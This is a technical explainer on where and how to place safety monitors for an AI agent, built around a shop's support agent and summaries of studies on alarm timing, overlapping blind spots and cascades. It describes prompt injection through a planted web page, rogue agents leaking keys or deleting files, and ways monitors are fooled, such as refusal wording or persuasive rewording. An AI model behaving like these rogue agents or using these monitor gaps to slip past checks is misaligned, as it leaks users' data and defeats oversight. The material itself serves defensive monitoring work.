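Suppose a run of the shop's agent has 12 steps. The recall page with its planted instruction arrives at step 4, the agent proposes the harmful call at step 6, and it writes the answer at step 12. The table's injection row gives detection rates of 70% at tool output, 60% at tool input and 20% at model output. We again assume that the monitors miss independently.

Misses have to count towards the average too, as the water competition showed. Here a miss counts as eight steps, the distance from the injection to the end of the run. The expected delays are then:

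- tool output alone: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 steps
- tool input alone: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 steps
- both: 0.3 × 4.4 = 1.32 steps, since the tool-input monitor matters only in the 30% of runs that get past tool output
- model output alone: 8 steps, because an alarm at step 12 comes as late as a miss

If the harmful call sends data out of the shop, only an alarm before that call runs can prevent the leak.

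| Monitors | Detection rate | Expected delay | Leaks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 70% | 2.4 steps | 70% |
| Tool input | 60% | 4.4 steps | 60% |
| Tool output and tool input | 88% | 1.32 steps | 88% |
| Model output | 20% | 8 steps | 0% |
| All three | 90.4% | 1.32 steps | 88% |

Adding the final check to the other two raises the detection rate but prevents no leak. It also saves no time, but that result depends on the delay assigned to a miss. If the harm continues after the run and a miss counts as 20 steps, the final check shortens the expected delay from 2.76 steps to 2.47.

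Expected delay can also exaggerate a difference. Monitoring tool input looks nearly twice as slow as monitoring tool output, but it prevents almost as many leaks because nothing harmful happens between steps 4 and 6. The shop therefore needs to know at which step the damage occurs.

### The last step at which an alarm helps

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on runs with three marked steps. The signal is the step where the risk becomes visible, the boundary is the step that breaks the policy, and the last preventable step is the latest one at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. In the example, the signal is at step 4, and the boundary and last preventable step are both at step 6.

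An agent can break a policy well before the damage is done. Suppose the planted instruction makes the agent approve a refund, and the shop pays out refunds overnight. The agent breaks the policy at step 6, but an alarm at model output, or a review that evening, can still stop the payment. A late alarm also helps if the agent has saved an email as a draft, or deleted a record that the shop can restore from a backup. Even after a leak, an alarm can protect other customers. Once the shop knows the recall page contains an attack, it can block the page before the next customer asks about the same kettle.

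During training, Gu and colleagues score the monitor's decision by where in the run it occurs. Before the signal, only letting the agent continue earns a positive score. Between the signal and the boundary, pausing to ask a question scores higher than stopping the run. At the last preventable step, only stopping earns a positive score. On five benchmarks, the monitor's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 46 points for the best earlier open-source monitor.

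The shop can apply the same idea to its own table by not counting alarms that come too late. Suppose a check at model output comes too late to stop injections and actions beyond the agent's authority. It can still stop private data in the answer, and harmful requests if the harm lies in the reply. Its score then falls from 0.27 to at most 0.16, while the scores of the other three checkpoints don't change.

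This changes the best pair when all checkpoints use the same number of units. The score for tool input and model output falls from 0.711 to at most 0.67, so tool input and tool output are now the best pair, at 0.682. With a budget of 11 units, monitoring tool output still takes too many units, but the advantage of model output over user input as the second monitor shrinks from 0.08 to at most 0.04. That advantage disappears if every harmful request does its damage through a tool call.

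### How StepShield measures timing

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon monitors notice that a coding agent has "gone rogue", meaning it has departed from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. The study started from 127 incident patterns. Some came from agents that members of the research team had supervised at work, including one that copied access keys to an outside server during a data migration. The rest came from public databases of attack techniques, software flaws and AI failures.

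For each pattern, GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote pairs of runs on the same task. In the clean run of each pair, the agent does the task as asked. For the rogue run, the prompt specified a violation and the step at which to introduce it. The runs have 3 to 20 steps, and the violation can start at any step from the second to the second-to-last.

Another language model then classified each run and located the first rogue step. Four of the paper's authors reviewed the runs where it disagreed with the intended label, along with a fifth of the others. They agreed closely on where violations began, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

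The main test uses 216 of the collection's 9,429 runs, 108 rogue and 108 clean. These come from incident templates that the team had not used to develop the monitors. Each monitor read one step at a time, before the step ran, and only its first alarm counted.

Felicia and colleagues define two measures of timing. The early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first alarm comes at the first rogue step or within three steps after it. The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the first rogue step to the first alarm. A negative gap means alarms come, on average, before the first rogue step.

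They tested four monitors. The first checks for 847 text patterns, such as suspicious commands, and the second enforces 23 categories of constraints, such as a ban on network calls to unapproved domains. The third is a language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and the fourth combines the patterns and the judge. The last column below is the early intervention rate multiplied by the detection rate.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap | Caught early, of all rogue runs |
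|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 steps | 20% |
| Constraint rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 steps | 2% |
| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 steps | 85% |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 steps | 30% |

The timing of the pattern rules was no better than chance, since an alarm at a random step would give an early intervention rate of about 0.24. The rules fired on average five steps before the violation because they reacted to text that is common in ordinary code. This also explains why they flagged more than three-quarters of the clean runs.

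The last column is needed because the early intervention rate leaves out missed runs. A monitor that caught one rogue run at the right moment and missed the other 107 would score a perfect 1.0.

### Why the hybrid did worse than the judge

The hybrid applies the pattern rules to every step and sends the judge only the steps that the rules can't classify as safe or rogue with high confidence, about a quarter of the total. This avoids most of the computation needed to run the judge on every step, but the judge can't correct the rules' most confident mistakes. The run stops if a rule wrongly flags harmless code with high confidence, and a rogue step that the rules confidently pass never reaches the judge. That may be why the hybrid detected fewer rogue runs than either the rules or the judge alone.

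Having the judge review every alarm before it takes effect might avoid the first problem, because the rules alone could then no longer stop a clean run. Felicia and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### How far the StepShield results carry

The judge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 generated runs. Its detection rate fell to 62% and its early intervention rate to 59%, so it caught about 37% of rogue runs early. Its false alarm rate rose to 36.4%, about twice the pattern rules' 18.6% on the same set.

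Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to the clean runs in the larger set. These came from the same templates the team had used to develop the rules, which made them too easy for the rules and too hard for the judge. This could explain the false alarm rates, but not why the judge missed so many more rogue runs. The judge still had the best timing on both sets, but whether it raised the fewest false alarms depends on the set.

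The judge's timing was also worse in longer runs. On the larger set, its early intervention rate fell from 0.71 in runs of up to eight steps to 0.47 in runs of 15 to 20. Many real tasks take more than 20 steps, and generated runs are cleaner than real logs.

The judge's early intervention rate also varied by type of failure. In the 216-run test, it was 1.0 for destructive actions but only 0.78 for data theft, the category closest to the shop's leaked address. These figures are rough because each category has only about 18 rogue runs.

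Three steps can also be too long to wait. A command that wipes a database does its damage at the first rogue step, so an alarm two steps later is too late, even though it still counts as early. In the 216-run test, the judge usually raised its alarm at the first rogue step, but on the larger set only 34% of its detections came within one step.

### Warnings before the violation

A monitor can also have good reason to raise an alarm before a violation happens. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the current state of a run to estimate how likely the run is to end in a violation. It raises an alarm when the run enters a mildly risky state, usually three or four steps before the violation. It caught 94.7% of violations, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%. A keyword monitor caught 44.7%, often too late, because it could react only when the agent called a dangerous tool. The percentages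 are consistent with a test of only 38 unsafe and 34 safe runs, so they may be quite uncertain.

Most of these warnings would count as premature under StepShield's definition. If the first rogue step in the kettle run is the harmful call at step 6, a tool-output monitor that catches the planted instruction at step 4 would also get no credit. The early intervention rate is therefore unsuitable for comparing monitors on tool output with monitors on tool input. Measuring from the signal step, as Gu and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

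*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also marks a window in each of its 1,139 generated runs, from the first warning sign to just before the harm becomes irreversible. In one run, the agent learns that some files carry a tag for critical assets, and later tries to delete them all without confirmation. A good monitor would interrupt the agent between these two points.

The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, interrupted inside the window and identified the right type of risk in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models interrupted too early in 47% of runs and too late in 0.4%. GPT-4o also drafted the labels, which may have helped its score, though human reviewers agreed with 90.4% of them. Newer models may do better.

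The usual error was interrupting too early, so the shop shouldn't tune a monitor only for a short detection delay. A monitor that flags every web page would have a detection delay of zero in the kettle run, but no customer would get an answer about a recall.

### The time that checks add

By Microsoft's estimate for Foundry, the 22 checks in the ten-call run add 1.1 to 2.2 seconds, though long texts or many active controls can increase this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. Two seconds would add little to that, though a customer in a chat window may be less patient.

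A slower check is not always a much better one. Felicia and colleagues tried three prompts for their judge on the larger set:

| Prompt | Time per step | Detection rate | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare question about whether the step is safe | 180 ms | 52% | 0.38 |
| Categories of violation, with examples | 320 ms | 62% | 0.59 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 890 ms | 64% | 0.61 |

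Over ten tool calls, the second prompt adds 1.4 seconds more than the first and improves both rates considerably. The third adds another 5.7 seconds but raises detection by only two percentage points. In a separate comparison, the judge was faster and had better timing when given the five preceding steps instead of the whole run.

A limit on added delay constrains placement like any other budget. If each check takes 100 milliseconds and the shop allows one second of added delay per run, it can monitor tool input or tool output, but not both. This assumes that the customer waits the full length of every check.

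### Blocking, parallel and later checks

A blocking check delays the run by its full duration, while a parallel check adds only the time it takes beyond the model's own work. Suppose the model needs two seconds to propose its first tool call. A half-second parallel check on the user's message adds no delay and finishes before any tool can run. A three-second check would finish after the first tool call has started, unless the software holds that call until the check is done. Holding the call adds one second to the user's wait, compared with three for a blocking check.

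| Type of check | Added delay | What an alarm can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The whole check | The action under review |
| Parallel | Only the part that outlasts the model's work | Later actions, and any action the software holds back |
| After the run | None | Harm that has not yet happened, and repeats in other runs |

Parallel checks suit user input best. In TrueFoundry's product, a check on the input starts at the same time as the model request, and the request is canceled if the check flags the input. A check before a tool call always blocks the call until the check finishes.

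The shop could treat tool output like user input. The model would start reading the recall page while the monitor checked it, and the software would hold the next tool call until the check finished. If the monitor flagged the page, the software would have to discard both the page and anything the model had proposed after reading it.

A check on a tool's input can safely run at the same time as the call only if running the call early can do no harm. The shop could query its own database during the check and keep the result from the model until the verdict arrives. It can't safely do this with a web search, because the search may leak the customer's address.

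The product may limit the choice between blocking after an alarm and only recording it. Microsoft supports both settings for models, but only blocking for agents. A company that wants to measure a monitor's false alarms before letting it stop customers' runs would need another way to do so.

OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents after they finish. According to IT Brief UK, a trade publication, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agents' tool use and internal reasoning within 30 minutes after a session ends. It assigns each case a category and a severity, and sends suspicious ones to people. Such a review doesn't delay the user, so the monitor can be slow and thorough. The review could find a backdoor that an agent left in the company's code before anyone uses it, but it can't retrieve data the agent has already sent out.

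People who supervise agents also choose between approving actions before they happen and watching the run. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They moved towards watching the run, which works only while there is still time to interrupt.

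### Which actions are worth the wait

OpenAI recommends a pause for human approval before actions with side effects, such as cancellations, edits, shell commands and sensitive calls to outside tools. If the reviewer needs hours, the software can save the run's state and resume from it after the decision. Such a wait is far longer than any automatic check, so an operator has to reserve human approval for a few actions.

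Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, running a thorough nine-second check only on irreversible calls would add an average of 0.7 seconds to a ten-call run, compared with 90 seconds for checking every call.

The shop's share could be much higher, because software engineering makes up almost half of the calls in Anthropic's sample and a support agent probably emails customers more often than a coding agent does. The classification also depends on what a call appears to do. A web search that looks harmless and easy to repeat can send a customer's address outside the shop, and the shop can't get it back.

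The shop should therefore choose when to check each action based on what the tool can do. Web searches and emails need a blocking check because they send data out, and any change the shop can't undo needs one too. Database lookups can run while their check is still in progress. The shop can review refunds at the end of the day, as long as the payments don't go out until overnight.

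## Overlapping monitors and shared blind spots

A second blocking check in front of the shop's mail tool is worth the extra delay only if it catches emails the first one misses. The scores so far come from multiplying the monitors' miss rates, which is valid only if the monitors miss independently. The tool output monitor misses 30% of injections and the tool input monitor misses 40%, so together they would miss 12% and catch 88%. But if the tool output monitor already catches every injection that the tool input monitor catches, the pair catches only 70%, the same as tool output alone, and its total score falls from 0.682 to 0.61. If the two never missed the same injection, they would catch all of them and score 0.73. The shop can't determine where its score falls between 0.61 and 0.73 from the separate detection rates alone.

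When monitors overlap, the true score is still submodular, so greedy selection keeps its guarantee, but the formula used to calculate the gains is wrong because it assumes that monitors miss independently. Monitors on tool input and model output together score 0.711 if that assumption holds, but 0.63 if they overlap as much as their detection rates allow. In the second case, it might be better to pair tool input with tool output, but this could not be seen from the formula.

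### Counting joint misses

To measure overlap, the shop has to run its monitors on the same test runs and note which ones raise an alarm. The monitors should only record during this test. If the first one blocked a run, the others would never get to judge it. Suppose the shop tests 100 runs that contain a planted instruction:

| | Tool input catches | Tool input misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output catches | 51 | 19 |
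| Tool output misses | 9 | 21 |

Both monitors miss the same 21 runs, compared with the 12 expected if their misses were independent. The tool-output monitor catches 70 runs by itself. Adding the tool-input monitor raises the total to 79, a gain of nine runs instead of the 18 expected under independence.

With these records, the shop can score any set of monitors directly instead of multiplying their miss rates. This also works for three or more monitors, where pairwise correlations are not enough.

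A correlation is still handy for comparing pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate of two monitors with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When the two miss rates differ, ρ can't reach 1. Its maximum here is about 0.80, so it is easier to read as a share of that maximum. This share shows how far the joint miss rate has moved from the independent prediction towards complete overlap. In the example, 21 is halfway between 12 and 30, so the overlap is 50%.

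Good monitors rarely miss the same failure, so testing for overlap takes many runs. If two monitors each miss 10% of failures, 50 test runs would produce on average half a joint miss if the monitors are independent and about three if their misses overlap by 50%. A tester could easily mistake one case for the other. Finding no joint misses is also weak evidence, because with a true joint-miss rate of 2.3%, a test on 129 failures would still find none about one time in 20.

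Overlap has the opposite effect on false alarms. If two monitors each flag 5% of harmless runs, together they flag almost 10% when their errors are independent, but only 5% when they flag the same runs. The shop wants monitors that catch different failures but make the same false alarms. It has to test the whole set here too. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards one at a time and estimated that together they would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the assembled set refused 83%.

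A majority vote among monitors limits false alarms, but *WAInjectBench* (2025), which tests prompt injection detectors for web agents, notes that voting misses more attacks than acting whenever any one detector raises an alarm.

### Joint misses on tool calls

According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a key unanswered question is whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance. Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) provides the most direct measurement for tool input. Yang collected monitors' verdicts on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a monitor should block. The monitors were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

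| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge cut misses by half, but would have cut them by about nine-tenths if the two judges' misses were independent. Yang calculates the equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the monitors' miss rates. By this measure, the two Claude judges count as ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, while the rules and Claude Opus count as about 2.1.

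Using a second judge from another company helped little. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek and paired it with each of the four original judges. Each pair was equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 layers, within the range for pairs of the original judges.

The table counts an action as caught if a monitor escalates it to a person for review. The OpenAI judge escalated 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. An operator should count an escalation as a catch only if somebody will review the action before it runs.

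A monitor's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to other monitors. Yang took every set of three judges and looked at the actions that none of the three had stopped, without counting escalations as catches. The rules caught 17 to 28 of these actions, depending on the set, while a fourth judge caught at most 13. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed.

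These results don't show that text-matching rules are a safe second layer everywhere. The rules were not written for cloud systems and related infrastructure, and they missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection from that area. On risky shell commands from another research team, every monitor missed most cases, and the rules' misses overlapped more with the judges'. Yang's tests detected no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges', but this doesn't establish that the misses are independent. The study also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the monitors.

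### Why monitors share blind spots

**The same or similar models.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question has three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. The result fits what Yang found for judges, although these models were answering exam questions rather than monitoring.

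Monitors trained on the same data can share a blind spot. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train monitors for chat replies. In these datasets, nearly all replies to harmful requests that contain refusal wording are labeled harmless. A monitor can learn to treat the wording itself as a sign of safety, although a reply can open with a refusal and then give harmful content. The paper also tested monitors on harmful replies with refusal wording added at the start. Monitors trained on these two datasets changed their verdict to harmless most often.

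Two monitors that see the same text can miss the same problem. If both receive only the search query at tool input, neither can tell whether an address in it belongs to the customer or to a repair centre. Yang's judges likewise saw the action but not a description of it. When Yang gave the DeepSeek judge a human-written description, its misses on the 87 harmful cloud actions fell from five to zero. Many of the descriptions named the threat, so ordinary context would probably help less. Monitors can also share a blind spot for language. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can parse.

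**Monitors can share the same policy wording.** If the shop's written policy forbids sharing customer data with "third parties" but doesn't say whether a search engine is one, two judges that follow the policy may both let the query through. All of Yang's judges used the same prompt template, which may explain some of their joint misses.

Some failures are also harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the injections are plainly worded and half are disguised. The monitor on tool output misses 10% of the plain ones and 50% of the disguised ones, and the monitor on tool input misses 20% and 60%. Their average miss rates are still 30% and 40%. Even if their misses are independent within each half, both monitors miss 2% of the plain injections and 30% of the disguised ones, or 16% overall, compared with the 12% predicted from the averages. Splitting the table's injection row into plain and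 disguised injections would correct this error.

Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of jailbreak safeguards, allowing for difficulty removed 71% of the correlation (excluding pairs with one unusually strong monitor). Yang's estimates for the judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty and whether escalations count as catches. Neither study could show that the rest comes from a weakness in how the monitors work.

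### Diversity without skill

Two monitors can behave very differently and still make a poor pair. In *FINHARNESS*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two scanners from the same security package on 311 tool steps in attacks on a finance agent. One scanner raised concerns about 158 steps. The other, a small prompt injection classifier, flagged none, so it added overhead without catching anything. Jia and colleagues explain that the classifier had learned typical injection phrases, while these attacks relied on tactics such as false authority and forged documents.

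*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale among 24 models that looked for deliberate backdoors in code. Weak monitors disagreed a lot, mostly because each made its own mistakes, while good monitors agreed more because they found the same backdoors. Pairing monitors from different model families gave no measurable gain over pairing equally capable ones from the same family.

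Jha then selected panels on one set of backdoors and tested them on another, using a score on which random guessing gets 0.05 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The best single monitor scored 0.733. The best panel of three scored 0.723, and a panel chosen only for low agreement scored 0.068. Earlier work that Jha builds on found that most of the varied panels of five beat a single call to a stronger model at about the same cost. Jha explains the difference by arguing that panels help less as their members improve.

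A second monitor may still be useful to the shop. Jha's panels averaged their members' suspicion scores, so a weak member's score could offset a good one's. If the shop acts on an alarm from any monitor, a weak monitor can't cancel another's catch, though it can add false alarms.

### A second monitor or a second checkpoint

If the shop already monitors tool input, it can add a different monitor there or put one at another checkpoint. The table below gives the total score for three options, assuming that a second monitor at tool input would have the same detection rates as the first.

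| Added to tool input | Extra cost | Independent misses | 50% overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second monitor at tool input | 10 | 0.759 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Monitor at model output | 1 | 0.711 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Monitor at tool output | 20 | 0.682 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Adding a second monitor at tool input is the best choice if the monitors are independent and the worst if they overlap completely. The middle column is the most realistic for two language-model judges, since the median overlap among Yang's pairs was 50%, or 70% with escalations counted as catches. At 50% overlap, adding a monitor at model output instead scores slightly higher for a tenth of the extra cost. That monitor adds 0.08 even under complete overlap, because it catches private data in answers. If alarms that come too late don't count, its score at 50% overlap falls to at most 0.65, the same as the second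 monitor at tool input.

The same model can also monitor both checkpoints, and the later text may give it information it lacked at the first. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) trained monitors to predict whether an exchange with a chatbot would be harmful. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored up to 0.885 when they could read the reply, but between 0.05 and 0.51 when they saw only the request. At least 93% of replies to requests labelled malicious were safe, so the request often doesn't determine the outcome.

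A second checkpoint helps less if the monitor can't interpret the text at either one. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 monitors on requests, on the reasoning a model writes before answering, and on final answers. When the original request was in code, two leading monitors did badly on both the reasoning and the final answers, with F1 scores between 15% and 39%. Harmful requests can also get past a combination of monitors that read different things. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) used one monitor that reads a model's internal state at two positions and another, Llama Guard 3, that reads text. The three models it examined answered 366, 411 and 568 harmful requests, reworded to be persuasive, that every check missed.

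To decide which check to add, the shop can read the runs that got past every monitor and see whether the evidence was in the text the monitors read. If it wasn't, a check at another checkpoint or with more context is the better choice. If it was, the shop needs a different kind of monitor.

### FinHarness and the missing comparison

FinHarness, which Jia and colleagues built for finance agents, combines a request monitor with a tool monitor. The request monitor uses fixed rules to score each user message for signs such as false urgency or an invented approval code, while the tool monitor scores each proposed tool call. The higher score becomes the risk of the step, and a language-model judge reviews the call. The system also shows the evidence to the agent, which can then refuse on its own.

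In tests on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases, FinHarness cut successful attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate cases fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. But Jia and colleagues did not report a run with just one of the two monitors removed, so these results can't show how much each monitor adds to the other.

The nearest comparison uses the stronger judge on every step. Attacks succeeded in 17.8% of cases with the judge alone and 8.4% with the rest of FinHarness added. That difference combines the effects of both monitors, FinHarness's memory, and the evidence it shows the agent.

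Before any tool had run, the request monitor raised a warning in 53 of the 107 attacks and in three of the legitimate cases. The judge stopped 26 attacks outright, 15 of which had such a warning, but the tool monitor might have supplied enough evidence to stop those 15 without it. Jia and colleagues would have to repeat the cases with each monitor removed in turn, and with both removed, to find out.

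FinHarness also shows how one monitor can pass a blind spot to another. In one attack, a message asked the agent to change an audit record, describing this as correcting a data entry error. A cheaper judge approved the first change. FinHarness then sent a stronger judge evidence that included the attacker's justification, and that judge approved two further changes as routine corrections.

The usual way to test a monitor's contribution is to remove it and measure how much detection drops. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that 16 of 19 layered defences were evaluated by removing or isolating their parts, and it questions whether the resulting drop in detection is that part's contribution. If two monitors are identical, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both loses every failure they caught. The drop measures only what a monitor adds to all the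 others. This is the right measure for deciding whether to remove that one monitor, but adding up several drops doesn't show the effect of removing several monitors at once.

### Redundant outputs in AgentSoV

Zhang and colleagues treat redundancy differently in AgentSoV, because they want to find where an error started. Their model of how errors travel between the stages of a run has two equations:

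*x*ₖ = *F*ₖ*x*ₖ₋₁ + *B*ₖ*u*ₖ + *H*ₖ*z*ₖ + *w*ₖ

*y*ₖ = *C*ₖ*x*ₖ + *v*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the hidden condition of the run at stage *k*, such as the amount of retrieval or reasoning error. The matrix *F*ₖ determines how much of the previous stage's error carries over, *u*ₖ is the information supplied to the stage, and *z*ₖ is any new error that starts there. The measurement *y*ₖ comes from the stage's visible output, and *w*ₖ and *v*ₖ are noise. In one illustration, 90% of a retrieval error persists into the next stage, which also gains a reasoning error 30% as large.

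The program learns the normal pattern from runs without failures. When a run fails, it looks for the starting stage that best explains how later outputs departed from that pattern.

To choose which outputs to observe, AgentSoV picks the set *S*, within a limit on its size, that maximises

log det(Σₗ *I*ₗ + η*I*),

where the sum runs over the stages in *S*, *I*ₗ is a matrix of what output *l* reveals about the possible errors, *I* is the identity matrix, and η is a tiny number that keeps the determinant above zero. Suppose an error can start in retrieval or in reasoning, and both change the final answer in the same way. Observing only the final answer gives a determinant close to zero, because it can't separate the two causes. A second output that mixes them in the same way leaves it close to zero. Adding the search result, which only a retrieval error affects, raises the determinant to about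 one if each output reveals one unit of information. Repetition therefore earns little credit.

The best number of stages to observe depended on the system. On 94 runs of Magentic-One, in which a coordinator directs specialist agents, observing 10% of the stages was as accurate as observing all of them. On 164 runs from BFCL, in which a single agent makes a series of tool calls, observing more stages helped. In AEGIS, a collection of runs by five cooperating agents, hiding the outputs of either of two agents improved accuracy, apparently because those outputs obscured the signs of the error. Adding a monitor can't lower the score *F*, however, because it never removes a catch.

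Even with full observation, most errors were not traced to the exact step. AgentSoV identified that step in 39.3% of the Magentic-One failures and 37.5% of the BFCL failures, compared with 31.5% and 16.5% for the best of three methods that asked GPT-5.5 to find it. The Magentic-One figure is based on only 54 failures.

All of these tests concern finding the source of a failure after the run has failed, and none measures whether a monitor would have raised an alarm in time. Zhang and colleagues also point out that no dedicated benchmark exists for placing monitors under a budget in multi-agent systems, so the 10% result is not a target for live monitoring.

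## Making each check cheaper with rules, filters and sampling

In the shop's table, a monitor on tool output takes 20 units per run, but the shop's budget is 11. The monitor could still fit the budget if each check took fewer units. Operators usually reduce the units used in one of three ways: they exempt low-risk actions by rule, run a lightweight filter before the full monitor, or check only a random share of items. All three let some failures through, so the shop has to weigh the units it saves against the failures it would miss.

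A monitor also costs less to run when it has less to read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost of a language-model monitor from the tokens it reads and writes, which are priced separately. If the monitor reads each new message once, the cost grows in proportion to the length of the run. If it rereads the whole record at every check, the cost grows with the square of the length. Suppose each tool call adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Over ten calls, the first monitor reads 10,000 tokens and the second reads 55,000. Over 100 calls, the first reads 100,000 and the second reads about five million.

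### Exempting low-risk actions

An exemption rule lets certain actions skip the monitor. The shop might exempt lookups in its own database, because they change nothing and send nothing outside the shop. If six of the ten calls in a run are lookups, monitoring tool input takes four units instead of ten. But the monitor now misses every failure that happens through a lookup, such as a customer getting the details of somebody else's order. If lookups account for 5% of the failures the monitor used to catch, the shop does 60% less monitoring and catches 5% fewer failures.

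Exemptions can also remove false alarms. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions with a small classifier and a language model. The classifier had learned to spot injection phrases in text, and it mistook ordinary actions, such as sending an email or writing a file, for attacks. When the classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, 14 of them because of the classifier. Under the default settings, the types of action that the classifier often misjudges go straight to the language model, and the system blocked none of the 50. This kind of exemption doesn't save much money, because a more expensive check replaces the cheap one.

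### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costly one only on what the cheap check flags or leaves uncertain. The cost per item is

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ the cost of the costly one and *f* the share of items that reach the second stage. If the cheap check costs 5% as much as the costly one and passes on 10% of items, the cascade costs 15% as much as running the costly check on everything.

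At that rate, the shop could monitor all four checkpoints with 4.8 units instead of 32. If the cascade loses a tenth of each monitor's catches, the score for all four falls from 0.853 to 0.80, assuming independent misses. This is still well above 0.711, the best score the shop can get with 11 units and no cascade. The two options would score the same if the cascade lost about a quarter of the catches.

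The saving depends on the first stage using much less compute than the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade that guards Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks. In one version, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic, so the cascade used about 43% as much compute as the second stage alone. Because the first stage checks all traffic, the cascade would still have used about a third as much if nothing had been flagged.

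A later version replaced the first stage with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations when it processes a text, so the probe needs very little extra computation. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system increases computation by about 1%. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't build such a probe, because it has no access to the activations.

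When the second stage reviews only the first stage's alarms, the cascade catches a failure only if both stages flag it. Suppose the first stage flags 93% of failures and the second would flag 90%. The cascade catches about 84% if the stages miss failures independently, and 90% if the first stage flags everything the second would. Overlap in what the stages catch therefore helps a cascade, although it makes a second blocking monitor less useful. The operator should set the first stage to flag too much, because the second stage can clear false alarms but never reviews the failures that the first stage missed.

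Another kind of cascade uses two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes cascades in which a probe scores each request to Google's Gemini model for signs of a cyberattack. Requests that score below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper one are counted as attacks, and those in between go to a language model. The best cascades used the language model on less than 10% of requests and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. One had a lower overall error at about a fiftieth of the language model's cost, though the error bars are wide enough that the true ranking could differ.

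The weaker hybrid that Felicia and colleagues tested in StepShield also used two thresholds, but its first stage was often wrong when its confidence was high. The first stage has to be reliable in those cases, and its reliability can change with the kind of text. Kramár and colleagues tested a standard probe that missed about 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in very long ones. A redesigned probe missed 3% of attacks in the very long prompts. If the shop puts a filter in front of its tool-output monitor, it should test the filter on pages as long as those its agent reads.

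A third design fixes the share of items that reach the second stage, which makes the amount of computation easy to predict. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, ranked conversations by a probe's score and sent a chosen percentage from the middle of the ranking to a language model. This often matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the computation. With one model, checking the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as checking all of them. However, the two-stage system did not beat the strongest language model.

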